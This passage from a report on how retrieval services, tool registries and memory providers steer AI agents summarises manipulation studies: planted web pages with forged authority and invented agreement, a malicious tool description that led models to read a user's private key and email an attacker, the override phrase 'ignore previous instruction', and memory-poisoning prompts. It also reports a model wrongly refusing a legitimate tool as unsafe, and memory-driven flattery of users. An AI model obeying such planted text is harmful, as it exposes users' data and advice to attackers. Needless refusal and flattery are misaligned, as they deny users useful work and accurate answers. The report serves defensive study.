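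*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchGEO, an experiment that tests how planted pages among real search results affect an agent's recommendations. The researchers wrote 44 requests for advice, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer IT. Thirteen models answered them using a search tool that returned up to ten stored Google results. The researchers then replaced one or three of these results with pages promoting an invented product or service, and counted the manipulation as successful whenever the agent recommended it. No model recommended the invented product or service when no pages were planted.

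Averaged over six kinds of manipulation, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also varied greatly by kind of manipulation.

| Manipulation | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent, hidden from human readers | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence, hidden from human readers | 2.4% | 18.2% |
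| A snippet that the page itself does not support | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Invented agreement among three sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority and agreement, linked by citations | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost always failed. The manipulations that worked looked like good evidence and contained no instructions. They worked best on questions about law and consumer IT. Combining authority, agreement and citations succeeded in 66% of consumer IT cases and 18% of finance cases.

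The success rates also leave out smaller changes. In 15% of the cases where that combination failed, the answer still moved substantially towards the promoted product compared with the same model's answer to unaltered results. An agent's review of its own answer is a weak check on such manipulation. Models rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers on consumer IT at an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate grading model gave 0.30.

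In a closer look at Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that invented agreement succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating one authoritative source two or three times made little difference. An intermediary can create apparent agreement without forging anything, simply by choosing which sources to return. If three of the sixty pages on Aldway are hostile, returning only those three would make the sources look unanimous. SearchGEO did not test this case, but its results suggest that the number of separate sources would matter.

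*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a claim can change a model's answer, even with no additional source behind it. The paper gave 13 open models two conflicting sets of facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's version appeared twice, all the models chose it over the government's. When that version appeared once, with two users named above it, they stayed with the government's.

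The two experiments differ enough to explain the disagreement. Schuster and colleagues had older, mostly smaller models choose between two answers without searching. Chen and colleagues tested repetition on one newer model, which had other results to consider and could recommend anything. Whether an agent discounts a press release repeated on five websites probably depends on the model and the task.

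### When rank matters

In SearchGEO, moving the planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the list also made no significant difference. That seems to contradict Xiao and Yu, who changed answers by swapping two results.

The main difference is probably how much the agents could read. Xiao and Yu's agents received three results with very short snippets and had to use one of their three tool calls to open each document. SearchGEO returned up to ten results at once, with the page text for about 70% of the real ones, and did not limit its agents' searches as tightly. This setup is closer to the condition in which Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence and mostly found no order effect. Usman's agents, which read all fifty posts about remote work, were similarly unaffected by reordering.

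The experiments also measured different things. Xiao and Yu counted which of two names an agent chose when the evidence was balanced, so a small influence could decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues counted recommendations of an unfamiliar product, and always moved the three agreeing pages as a group. They tested rank only on Gemini 3 Flash, with at most 44 requests for each position. Invented agreement succeeded 77% of the time at the top and 64% in the middle, but the sample was too small to distinguish that gap from chance, or to detect an effect as small as GLM-5's 7.6 points.

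*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) also supports the explanation based on reading. It examined systems that put retrieved passages directly into the model's context. Arranging the passages to match the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. Over 60% of queries had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten, so a favourable position helped misleading passages as well as useful ones.

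When agents must choose what to open, the order of results affects what they read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Search Shapes Conclusions*, 2026) gave agents the same collection of medical studies, with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 by the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies the agents read differed between the two orders by 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the analysis.

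Ranking gives a retrieval service more power when the service returns short snippets to an agent that opens few pages, such as ChatGPT's fast mode. A service that sends the full text of every result gives up much of that power but still decides which results to send. Order also affects how agents choose tools and how human voters respond to search results, which later sections cover.

### Whether better models would be enough

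The choice of model mattered a great deal in SearchGEO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 manipulations, often noting that the planted pages looked coordinated and basing its answer on the other pages. One could therefore argue that deployers should just buy better models and that intermediaries need no special governance. The models in SearchGEO were all available by May 2026, and Xiao and Yu tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Newer models, including the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 generations, have since been released and may resist manipulation better.

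However, a model that resists planted pages may also reject legitimate tools. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant, in ten high-stakes tasks such as payroll and trading. With no planted pages, the model gave no useful answers and wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten tasks. It made no such mistake in eleven questions about other tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. But a model that protects its user by distrusting unfamiliar names could also reject honest new firms, and those firms would have no way of knowing why.

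A model can also resist in one setting and fail in another. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly as robust as Claude in the main experiment, but when the researchers planted invented agreement about a fake OpenClaw add-on, both it and GPT-5.5 recommended the add-on in all ten tasks and supplied the command to install it. The GPT models searched very little in the main experiment, so Chen and colleagues suggest that they resisted by relying on what they had learned in training. If so, they would have less to rely on with newer products or a small supplier like Aldway.

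The program around the model also affects the result. Under OpenClaw's standard configuration, a single forged authority's success rate rose from 27% to 59% against Gemini 3 Flash but fell against DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7. A prompt telling agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the overall attack success rate for all three, but only from 31% to 25% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues also warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers". In both the Claude and GPT families the cheaper model did worse, and deployers often choose cheaper models.

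The argument is weakest where an intermediary leaves evidence out. Opus 5 used the right document perfectly whenever it opened it, yet its order effect was larger than that of the cheaper Haiku 4.5, because it usually didn't open it. A document that the service never returns is a harder case, since the agent can't open it at all. Xiao and colleagues work out how little an agent can then conclude. If m is the average score of the documents the agent can reach and ρ is the share it cannot, the average θ of the whole collection lies somewhere in the range

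(1 − ρ)m − ρ ≤ θ ≤ (1 − ρ)m + ρ

Suppose the retrieval service returns five of its sixty pages on Aldway, all five count fully against the foundry (m = −1), and the agent can't get the other 55 (ρ = 55/60). The average of all sixty could be anywhere from −1 to 0.83, so the full record could be damning or largely favourable. Reasonable assumptions about the missing pages would narrow the range, but they depend on how the service selects pages, which the agent can't check from the five it has.

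A capable agent could respond by searching again, but further searches through the same service would protect it less from an intermediary than they did in the SearchGEO experiment. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most of any model in that experiment, averaging almost five searches per request. SearchGEO models an outsider who can plant pages only in the results for certain queries, and follow-up searches with different wording returned clean results. An intermediary can disfavour a page however the agent words the search.

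## How tool registries admit tools and how agents choose among them

The operator of a tool registry decides which tools to admit and how they appear when an agent, or the person setting it up, chooses one. More can go wrong here than with a retrieval service, because a bad tool can mislead an agent just as a bad page can, and may also receive the agent's files, send its emails or handle its payments.

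### What registries check

Some registries are only indexes. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and a link to files that the provider keeps elsewhere, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other registries also store the files, so their operators can scan them and see when they change. If a registry stores only a link, its operator has to keep checking what the link leads to.

The official MCP Registry stores no code. Publishers use a GitHub account, an internet domain's records or a website to prove that they own the names they use, according to Model Context Protocol. The Registry also checks that the publisher owns the software package behind an entry. For example, if a package is written in the programming language Rust, its author must include a line of visible text linking it to its registry name, according to Model Context Protocol.

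After that, the maintainers intervene little. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the Registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Users can report such entries, and maintainers can block them after publication. Socket, a software-security company, quotes a maintainer as saying that the project would leave source code to the sites that host it and postpone code scanning and countermeasures against malicious tool descriptions. The *MCP Registry FAQ* describes quality assessment as "explicitly out of scope".

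A good argument for this restraint is that a central operator grading every tool would need a large staff and would hold power over every provider. But proof of ownership shows only who published a tool. In the foundry case, the provider of the credit-check tool could prove that it owns its domain and still falsely promise "complete risk coverage". A marketplace or the deployer would have to test that promise, and either may assume that the other has done so.

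### Dead links and abandoned names

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined 67,057 servers in six registries. They collected the data in June and July 2025, about two months before the official Registry opened. Two of the registries, Smithery and the general software registry npm, stored files. The other four were mainly indexes, and 99% of their 52,539 entries pointed to GitHub.

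The four indexes had 1,379 dead links in all, ranging from 0.14% of links at Pulse MCP to 6.75% at mcp.so. Dead links are a security problem because GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. A stranger who registers the name and recreates the missing project takes over its registry entry, along with any reputation it had. Li and Gao found 212 entries open to this takeover. Another 304 relied on GitHub redirecting visitors from an account's old name to its new one, and the redirect stops if someone else registers the old name.

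Together these make up about 1% of the index entries. Li and Gao checked whether the names were free but did not try to take any over, and some recently deleted names may still have been in the 90-day waiting period. The official Registry's daily checks, which update an entry when its project moves, should close part of this gap.

Ownership checks give less protection against similar names. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Having different maintainers isn't evidence of bad intent, but a user who wants a particular company's tool could easily install a stranger's, even if both publishers have proved that they own their names.

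Li and Gao also built a scanner, MCPInspect, and ran it on servers from the four indexes. It flagged 833 servers as having exploitable flaws, such as running text supplied by the model as program code without checking it. When they inspected 41 of these by hand, they found real flaws in 37. The share of flawed servers ranged from 1.2% at MCP Store to 4.4% at mcp.so.

Only 18 servers had suspicious descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations of known attacks. But the scanner searched for phrases resembling "ignore previous instruction" and for labels designed to grab a model's attention, so it would not flag a description that misleads through ordinary sales language.

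### Why one approval is not enough

Li and Gao wrote a malicious description for a tool that adds two numbers, instructing the model to read the user's private security key first and pass the contents to the tool. They tested this type of attack five times on each of ten combinations of host application and model, and it succeeded every time on seven of them. In another test, the adding tool's description made agents send an email to the attacker's address through a different, legitimate tool, without needing to call the adding tool.

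The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. In the SearchGEO experiment, newer models almost always ignored hidden instructions in web pages. They may be less likely to ignore such instructions in tool descriptions, though, because an agent has to follow a description to some extent to use the tool.

Reviewing a tool before admitting it would catch some of these attacks, but the host application gets the tool's description from the provider's server, and the provider can change it after the review. The hosts that Li and Gao tested fetched new descriptions when they restarted and did not check them. A common command for starting a server can also download the latest version of its code each time.

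Repeated reviews shorten the time agents are exposed to a harmful change, but don't eliminate it. If a registry rechecks its listings every 90 days, a harmful change made at a random time will stay up for 45 days on average before the next check. If the provider makes the change just after a review, it will stay up for nearly 90 days. A host could avoid this exposure by comparing each tool's description with the approved one whenever it connects, but it would need pinned versions or signed listings to do this.

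### A common format for finding tools

Registries use different formats, so a program that searches several has to handle each format separately. *AI Catalog*, a draft standard, defines a common format. A company can list its MCP servers, agents, datasets and other resources in a file published at a standard address on its website. Each entry must have an identifier, a name, a type, and either the resource's own documentation or a link to it. A description is optional.

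The draft defines three levels of catalog. A Minimal catalog is a plain list. A Discoverable one adds information about who runs it and how to find it, and a Trusted one adds evidence that others can verify. This evidence goes in a "Trust Manifest", which can contain a digital signature, security certificates and a record of where the resource came from. It can also include a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A client is supposed to reject a file that doesn't match its digest.

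All this verification is optional for the client. The digest also covers only the file that the entry points to. In the draft's weather service example, that file is a "server card" describing the server, so a host would still need to check the tool descriptions that the running server sends later.

Jones (2026), in *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, presents the standard on behalf of the Agentic AI Foundation and warns that "discovery without trust only helps unsafe systems spread faster". She explains that each registry would keep its own ranking and approval process. The standard would therefore make tools easier to find without determining which one an agent sees first. It is still at an early stage. The working group was finalising version 0.9 when Lane (2026), in *What 102 AI Catalogs Say About The Identifier Change*, reviewed published catalogs in November 2026.

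A related proposal, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), would give an intermediary more of the choice. Most agents now receive descriptions of all their connected tools in their context, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. Under the proposal, a separate search service would find suitable tools and return a short list. It could use signals such as the publisher's identity and how often others use a tool.

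Each result would have a relevance score. API Evangelist, Lane's website on software interfaces, notes that the specification forbids treating this score as a rating of safety or trustworthiness. Agents might not respect that distinction, since the models in the experiments below often gave weight to signals unrelated to a tool's suitability.

### An agent that ignored the library catalogue

In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?* (2026), Aaron Tay, who writes about librarianship, describes connecting an agent to several academic search tools, including scite, Consensus and a connector he had made for Primo, a library search system. When he gave the agent the same prompt repeatedly, it sometimes chose scite, sometimes Consensus and occasionally both, but it consistently ignored Primo, even when Primo was the most logical choice.

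This is one person's experience, and the description of his homemade connector may have been weak. But a user who saw only the answer would not have known that the agent had skipped the library's holdings. Several controlled experiments have tested what could cause such a preference.

### Praise, specifications and order

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether sales language changes an agent's choice of tool. In each trial, a model received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. The listings differed in one feature, such as a sentence of praise, and Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders. The main study used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

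The praise contained no checkable claims. Examples were calling a tool "world-class" or popular with developers, citing unnamed experts, and promising that users would be delighted. For comparison, other listings had a verifiable specification, such as a weather forecast's resolution of 9 km. The table shows how much each addition raised the tool's pick rate, the share of trials in which the agent chose it.

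| Addition to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano (points) | GPT-5.4-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Expert approval | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Verifiable specification | +28 | +40 |

A fact that the deployer could check affected the pick rate about as much as the word "world-class". The combined praise also raised the pick rate on types of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was fixed, by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on those tasks, but the tests were small. The main results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

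Order had an even larger effect. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first at a rate about 72 percentage points higher than the second. Strong praise could outweigh order for nano, which chose a praised tool in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool in first place. For mini, praise and first place had about the same effect.

Wang had earlier run less controlled experiments on five models, comparing a sales-heavy description of a tool with a neutral one. All five preferred the sales-heavy description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 95%. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and implied extra capabilities, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. When both descriptions were neutral, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek usually chose the first one listed, while Claude chose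 it 21% of the time.

The host application can introduce an order effect too. Li and Gao gave Cursor, a programming assistant, two tools with the same name from different servers. Cursor ran the one listed first, regardless of which one the model selected. Improving the model would not fix this, because the error happened after the model chose.

### When praise outweighs a tool's limits

So far the competing tools could both do the job, but Wang also praised tools that could not. Neither nano nor mini ever chose a tool that lacked the country or language the task needed, however much praise it had. When the tool's limit was a number too small for the task, nano often chose it because of the praise.

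| Task | Limits of the two tools | Wrong choice without praise | Wrong choice with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 or 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 or 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |

On average, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. Mini's rose from 0% to 21% on the two tasks Wang gave it, and all its errors were in the search for 15 sources. The file task may have been hardest because it required converting between megabytes and gigabytes, but four tasks are too few to establish the reason. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, so that breakdown is less certain than the overall effect of praise.

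Wang then moved the limits from the prose into labelled fields such as "maximum recipients: 500". With these fields and no praise, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% when it read prose with praise.

The fields account for only part of the improvement. Nano chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise, and 75% of the time when the fields were added but the praise remained. Compared with praised prose, adding the fields gains 26 points and removing the praise gains 35. Once the praise is gone, adding the fields gains only about 4 more. For mini, removing the praise helped, but adding the fields alone did not. A registry that could make only one of these changes would do better to remove the praise.

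### Ten thousand requests

Suppose agents that behave like nano and mini choose between two equally good tools with identical listings. If the first tool's pick rate is 72 percentage points higher than the second's, and the two rates add up to 100%, the agents pick the first tool 86% of the time and the second 14%.

| Order shown to the agent | Requests to A | Requests to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 8,600 | 1,400 |
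| B first | 1,400 | 8,600 |
| Random for each request | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |

Swapping the order moves 7,200 requests from A to B, though neither tool has changed. If each provider charges €0.05 per request, A's income falls from €430 to €70. The first place is therefore valuable, and an operator could sell it, although Wang knew of no registry that auctions positions as search engines do.

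The totals can also hide the effect. If half the requests came instead from agents like Claude, which chose the first of two neutral listings 21% of the time, the first tool would get 1,050 requests from these agents and 4,300 from the rest. Its total of 5,350 would look nearly fair, but most individual choices would still depend on the order.

Providers have a similar incentive to add praise. Wang measured how much praise multiplies the odds of an agent choosing a tool, and called this number κ. If only one of two equal tools has praise, its share of requests is κ/(1 + κ). Compared with the fair share of one half, the relative gain is

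(κ/(1 + κ) − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

The gain is 0.92 for nano, where κ is about 23, and 0.82 for mini, where κ is about 10. Adding praise is profitable if it costs less than that fraction of the provider's income from its fair share. The same threshold applies if the rival already uses praise, because a provider without it gets only 1/(1 + κ) of the requests. When both use praise, each gets half of the requests, as it would if neither did, but both have paid for the praise. Neither can stop alone without losing most of its requests, so Wang looks to registries for a remedy.

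### Tuning a listing automatically

Wang's praise was ordinary advertising. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a provider optimises its listing. A language model rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds, basing each new version on how often an agent chose the tool over four competitors across 100 requests. The researchers kept the best version. They also tested adding fixed text that called the tool the most effective, trusted by OpenAI, actively maintained and used by over 100,000 people.

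As a defence, the agent's model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing. The table shows average pick rates.

| Model | Original listing | Optimised | Optimised, then neutralised | Fixed addition | Fixed addition, then neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
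| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

For five of the six models, four stock sentences worked better than the automated method. But the optimised listings kept more of their advantage after neutral rewriting, probably because the bias was in the choice of facts and in the tool's name, which the rewriting didn't change. When Sneh and colleagues optimised the listing against an agent that already used this rewriting as a defence, DeepSeek picked the tool 60% of the time, up from 49%.

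A filter for unnatural text would not have caught the optimised descriptions, which read at least as naturally as the originals. The provider could reach a pick rate of around 60% even without seeing users' requests or its competitors' listings.

### Uneven choices without manipulation

Agents also have strong preferences when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, took real listings from a commercial marketplace and sorted them into ten groups of five tools that do the same job. Seven models each handled 100 requests per group, with the order rotated so that every tool came first equally often. The researchers measured how far the choices were from an even split:

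δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to tool i, and K is the number of tools. If one of five tools gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4, so 40% of the requests would have to move to make the split even. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ once for the tools and once for their positions in the list, then averaged the two. The average ranged from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

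Most of the models favoured the same tools, so a provider that one agent ignores may also lose business from many others. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, but the seven features the researchers measured together explained less than 40% of the variation.

Promotional words had little effect in this study, which seems to contradict Wang, but the difference is probably due to the methods. Blankenstein and colleagues counted positive words such as "efficient" and "robust" and looked for correlations among 50 existing tools that differed in many ways at once. Wang added concentrated praise to otherwise matched listings, which makes its effect much easier to detect. The correlations suggest that the wording of ordinary listings matters less than how well they match the request, but they don't rule out a large effect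 from deliberate praise.

Familiarity from training also affects which tools agents choose. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text full of references to one tool, the rate at which the model picked that tool rose from 0.6% to about 12%. A provider that fills the web with articles about its product could therefore gain an advantage that no registry could detect from the tool's listing. Unfamiliarity might partly explain Tay's result, since no model could have read about his homemade connector in training.

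To reduce the bias, the researchers had a second model identify every tool that could handle the request, then picked one of those at random. This lowered the average δ for GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094. The second model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable.

### Three rules for registries

Wang recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in structured fields, hide providers' sales text from agents choosing a tool, and randomise the order of tools. The experiments support each change, though nobody has tested all three together in a working registry, or on the largest current models.

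Agents and their deployers can do some of this themselves, but less reliably. In Wang's exploratory tests, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool worked better, cutting its pick rate by 26 to 34 points in four models, but it had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3. The label also requires the registry to know who has paid and to disclose it.

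Structured fields would take a registry the most work. Someone has to choose the fields for each type of tool and verify the entries, and Wang did not test verification. False numbers in official-looking fields might mislead agents more than praise does. Fields also favour what is easy to count. A credit-check tool could list the countries and court registers it covers, which would have shown that the promise of "complete risk coverage" in the Aldway case was empty. Stating how often its "elevated risk" rating is right would be much harder. The operator that picks the fields also decides what providers compete on, a responsibility that the official MCP Registry has deliberately avoided.

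Hiding sales text takes less work, but it can remove useful information, such as a true claim that a tool is actively maintained and has 100,000 users. Removing too much text can also make the bias worse. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the descriptions of tools and the explanations of their inputs, the two models they tested chose less evenly among the tools.

A registry could replace providers' claims with its own measurements, such as error rates, response times or user ratings. Agents respond to such signals. In Wang's exploratory tests, star ratings made all five models pick the promoted tool less often, by 13 to 42 percentage points. But whoever controls the ratings gains much of the influence that providers lose. Download counts, which the official Registry is considering, would favour the tools that agents already prefer, and providers could inflate them.

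A registry also can't enforce the rule alone. It can hide sales text in its own listings, but once an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends its own descriptions. The host application would have to replace these with approved versions.

Random order does almost no harm when the tools are equally good and the list is short. In a long list, it would discard useful ranking, so the registry would first have to filter out unsuitable tools and would sometimes remove a suitable one by mistake. Shuffling also makes an agent's behavior harder to reproduce unless someone records the order it received.

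Shuffling the list is a milder step than picking the tool at random, as Blankenstein and colleagues did. An agent can still choose the better tool from a shuffled list, and nano's bias toward the first tool listed disappeared when only one tool covered the right country or language. A random pick ignores quality. If one tool fails on 1% of requests and another on 10%, splitting requests evenly between them gives a failure rate of 5.5%, compared with 1% for always using the better tool.

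All three rules apply only to the tools an agent sees. The marketplace in the foundry case had eleven suitable credit-check tools and showed two. Even if it had described those two in verified fields, removed all praise and shuffled their order for each request, the agent could not have chosen any of the other nine.

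## Context and memory services that add information without being asked

A context provider adds text to an agent's context without a request from the model. In the foundry case, a provider selected three passages of purchasing policy and an old note about a late delivery before the model read the buyer's question.

Developers want information added automatically because, as Microsoft explains, a model calls a tool only if it detects a need for one. An agent with a policy-search tool might approve an order without searching the policy. With a context provider, the developer can make sure that every request includes some policy text. However, this text takes up space each time, and irrelevant passages can make answers worse.

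### From trigger to write-back

The details vary between products, but the cycle usually goes like this:

1. A new request triggers the provider.
2. The provider searches its store and selects a few items.
3. It may summarise them to save space.
4. It inserts the result into the agent's context. If a developer has connected several providers, Microsoft's toolkit merges their text in the order in which the developer registered them.
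5. After the agent answers, the provider writes back. A model extracts facts from the exchange, and the service adds them to the store or uses them to change existing entries.

For the selection, many services compare vectors, as retrieval services do. Some also give recent items a bonus:

score = similarity + λ × d^age

Here λ is the weight of the bonus, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the bonus fades. Whoever chooses λ and d decides how quickly the agent stops seeing old material, even if the service never deletes anything.

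### Four types of service

In the memory services Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, a language model selects what to store from each conversation and how to word it, while the service's design determines what happens when a new fact replaces an old one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested all three on 150 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and returned the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, this rose to 83%. With one of the two models tested, LangMem tended to merge old and new facts into a single chronology.

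An older release of Mem0 checked new facts against stored ones before saving them, but a newer release did not. A deployer that upgraded would have changed what its agent forgets, perhaps without noticing. Deployers can read the stored entries and, if the software is open source, the code. But neither release returned the date a fact became valid.

Company knowledge catalogues such as Glean gather material from workplace applications. The employer chooses which applications to connect, and the catalogue's operator ranks the material. The applications' owners can also restrict what the catalogue collects. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, reports that Atlassian, Notion and Salesforce, which owns Slack, were limiting Glean's access while launching competing products. A deployer can open its own documents, but it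 would need the operator's logs to learn which ones the catalogue left out.

Documentation services, such as Upstash's Context7, supply coding agents with passages from the manuals of software libraries. A library's maintainers write the manual, and the service divides it and selects which passages to return. A developer can check a passage against the published manual, though an outdated passage may look normal.

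Publishers and aggregators offer connectors to their article collections, much like the academic search tools that Tay connected to his agent. Silverchair, which sells technology to publishers, points out that a connector's operator sees each query and can filter or reorder the results before the model receives them. Neither the model nor the user can see what the operator withheld. If a scholarly society is paid according to how often its articles appear, the operator also influences the society's income and supplies the figures used to calculate it.

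Documentation services and publishers' connectors usually don't run until the model calls them. They become context providers in the strict sense only when a deployer sets them to run automatically.

### Why an error in memory lasts

A bad memory can affect more tasks than a bad search result because it can return in any later session on a similar subject. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to plant favourable memories of themselves in AI assistants. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, so that clicking one also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All were real businesses, some in health and finance. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Users of its Copilot assistant can view and delete saved memories, but they first have to suspect that something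 is wrong.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured how long a single error lasts in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026). They built 144 conversations of 15 turns, put a false statement in the assistant's third reply, and followed its effects over the next 12 turns. In some versions the error entered the assistant's memory, in others it influenced only the user's next question, and in others it did both. They compared these with a version that had no error.

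When the error reached the agent by both routes, it appeared in roughly 60% of the next replies. By the twelfth turn, introducing the error raised the share of replies that contained it by only 4 to 7 percentage points. But the error often stayed in memory after it had disappeared from ordinary replies, and direct questions could bring it back. Correcting the memory alone removed 70% of the remaining effect, compared with 28% for correcting the conversation alone and 98% for both. A buyer who tells the agent it was wrong about Aldway may therefore fix that day's answer but leave the stored note unchanged.

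The two models in this experiment were small, and the researchers used only cases in which the error had entered memory, so the results give little indication of how often errors enter memory. The error gradually faded from a memory that the system kept rewriting, but persisted in one that stored each exchange separately.

Deleting a bad entry from an agent's memory may not end its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent can follow a faulty rule, store a record of what it did, and later derive the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule leaves the record and any newer copies of the rule in place. The researchers found associations between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove it. Their alternative keeps records of past tasks, writes fresh guidance for each task, and discards it afterward. It had the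 highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test.

Repeated rewriting can also damage memories that started out correct. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through the set repeatedly, updating its notes after each puzzle with the correct solutions available. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, using the same evidence, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

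### Memories that lose their source

A summary can keep a claim but omit who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of conversations for *When Memory Becomes Authority*, with the same claim in both, such as where the user lives. In one conversation the user stated the claim, while in the other it came from a source with no authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report. Seven models then wrote memories using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real memory services.

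In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave the claim more authority than its source justified. This happened in 18% of cases on average, and in most of the other cases the system didn't store the claim at all. Agents that received such memories without a source took an unauthorised action about half the time. In a test of the whole process, labels recording each memory's authority cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 17% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

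The note about Aldway's late delivery could have come from the manufacturer's own delivery records or from a rival foundry's sales email, and the agent can't tell which once the source is gone. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that loss of source was the sharpest failure across the memory systems it tested, and that this failure grew as systems compressed more. An ordinary programming oversight can cause this loss. In a system described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the step that merged memories copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the others, including the count of evidence supporting each memory.

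Memory can also make an agent too agreeable. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) found that memory services often stored a user's misconception without the correction that followed it. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy in 19% of tests without memory and in roughly 37 to 45% with it.

### An old spending limit

Suppose the pump manufacturer lets its agent approve purchases of up to €10,000. The company later lowers the limit to €5,000, and someone adds the new rule to the store without removing the old one.

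1. A buyer asks the agent to order €7,400 worth of steel moulds.
2. The context provider compares the request with both rules. The old rule scores 0.83 and the new one 0.81, because the old wording happens to be closer to the buyer's.
3. The provider has room for one rule and inserts the old one.
4. The agent checks €7,400 against €10,000 and approves a purchase it should have refused.
5. The provider writes back that the agent approved a €7,400 order, which may make the next such order look routine.

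A bonus for recent items could prevent this. If the old rule is 400 days old, the new one is 30 days old, λ is 0.2 and d is 0.99 per day, their scores become 0.834 and 0.958, so the new rule ranks higher. But the same bonus would favour a trivial note from yesterday over an old rule that still applies.

In Murshed's main test, which used 468 real facts that had changed, ranking by similarity alone put an outdated version first 53% of the time. That is an average over many facts, but a company with two fixed rules and similarly worded requests would tend to get the same rule each time, so its agent might handle either nearly every affected purchase wrongly or none of them.

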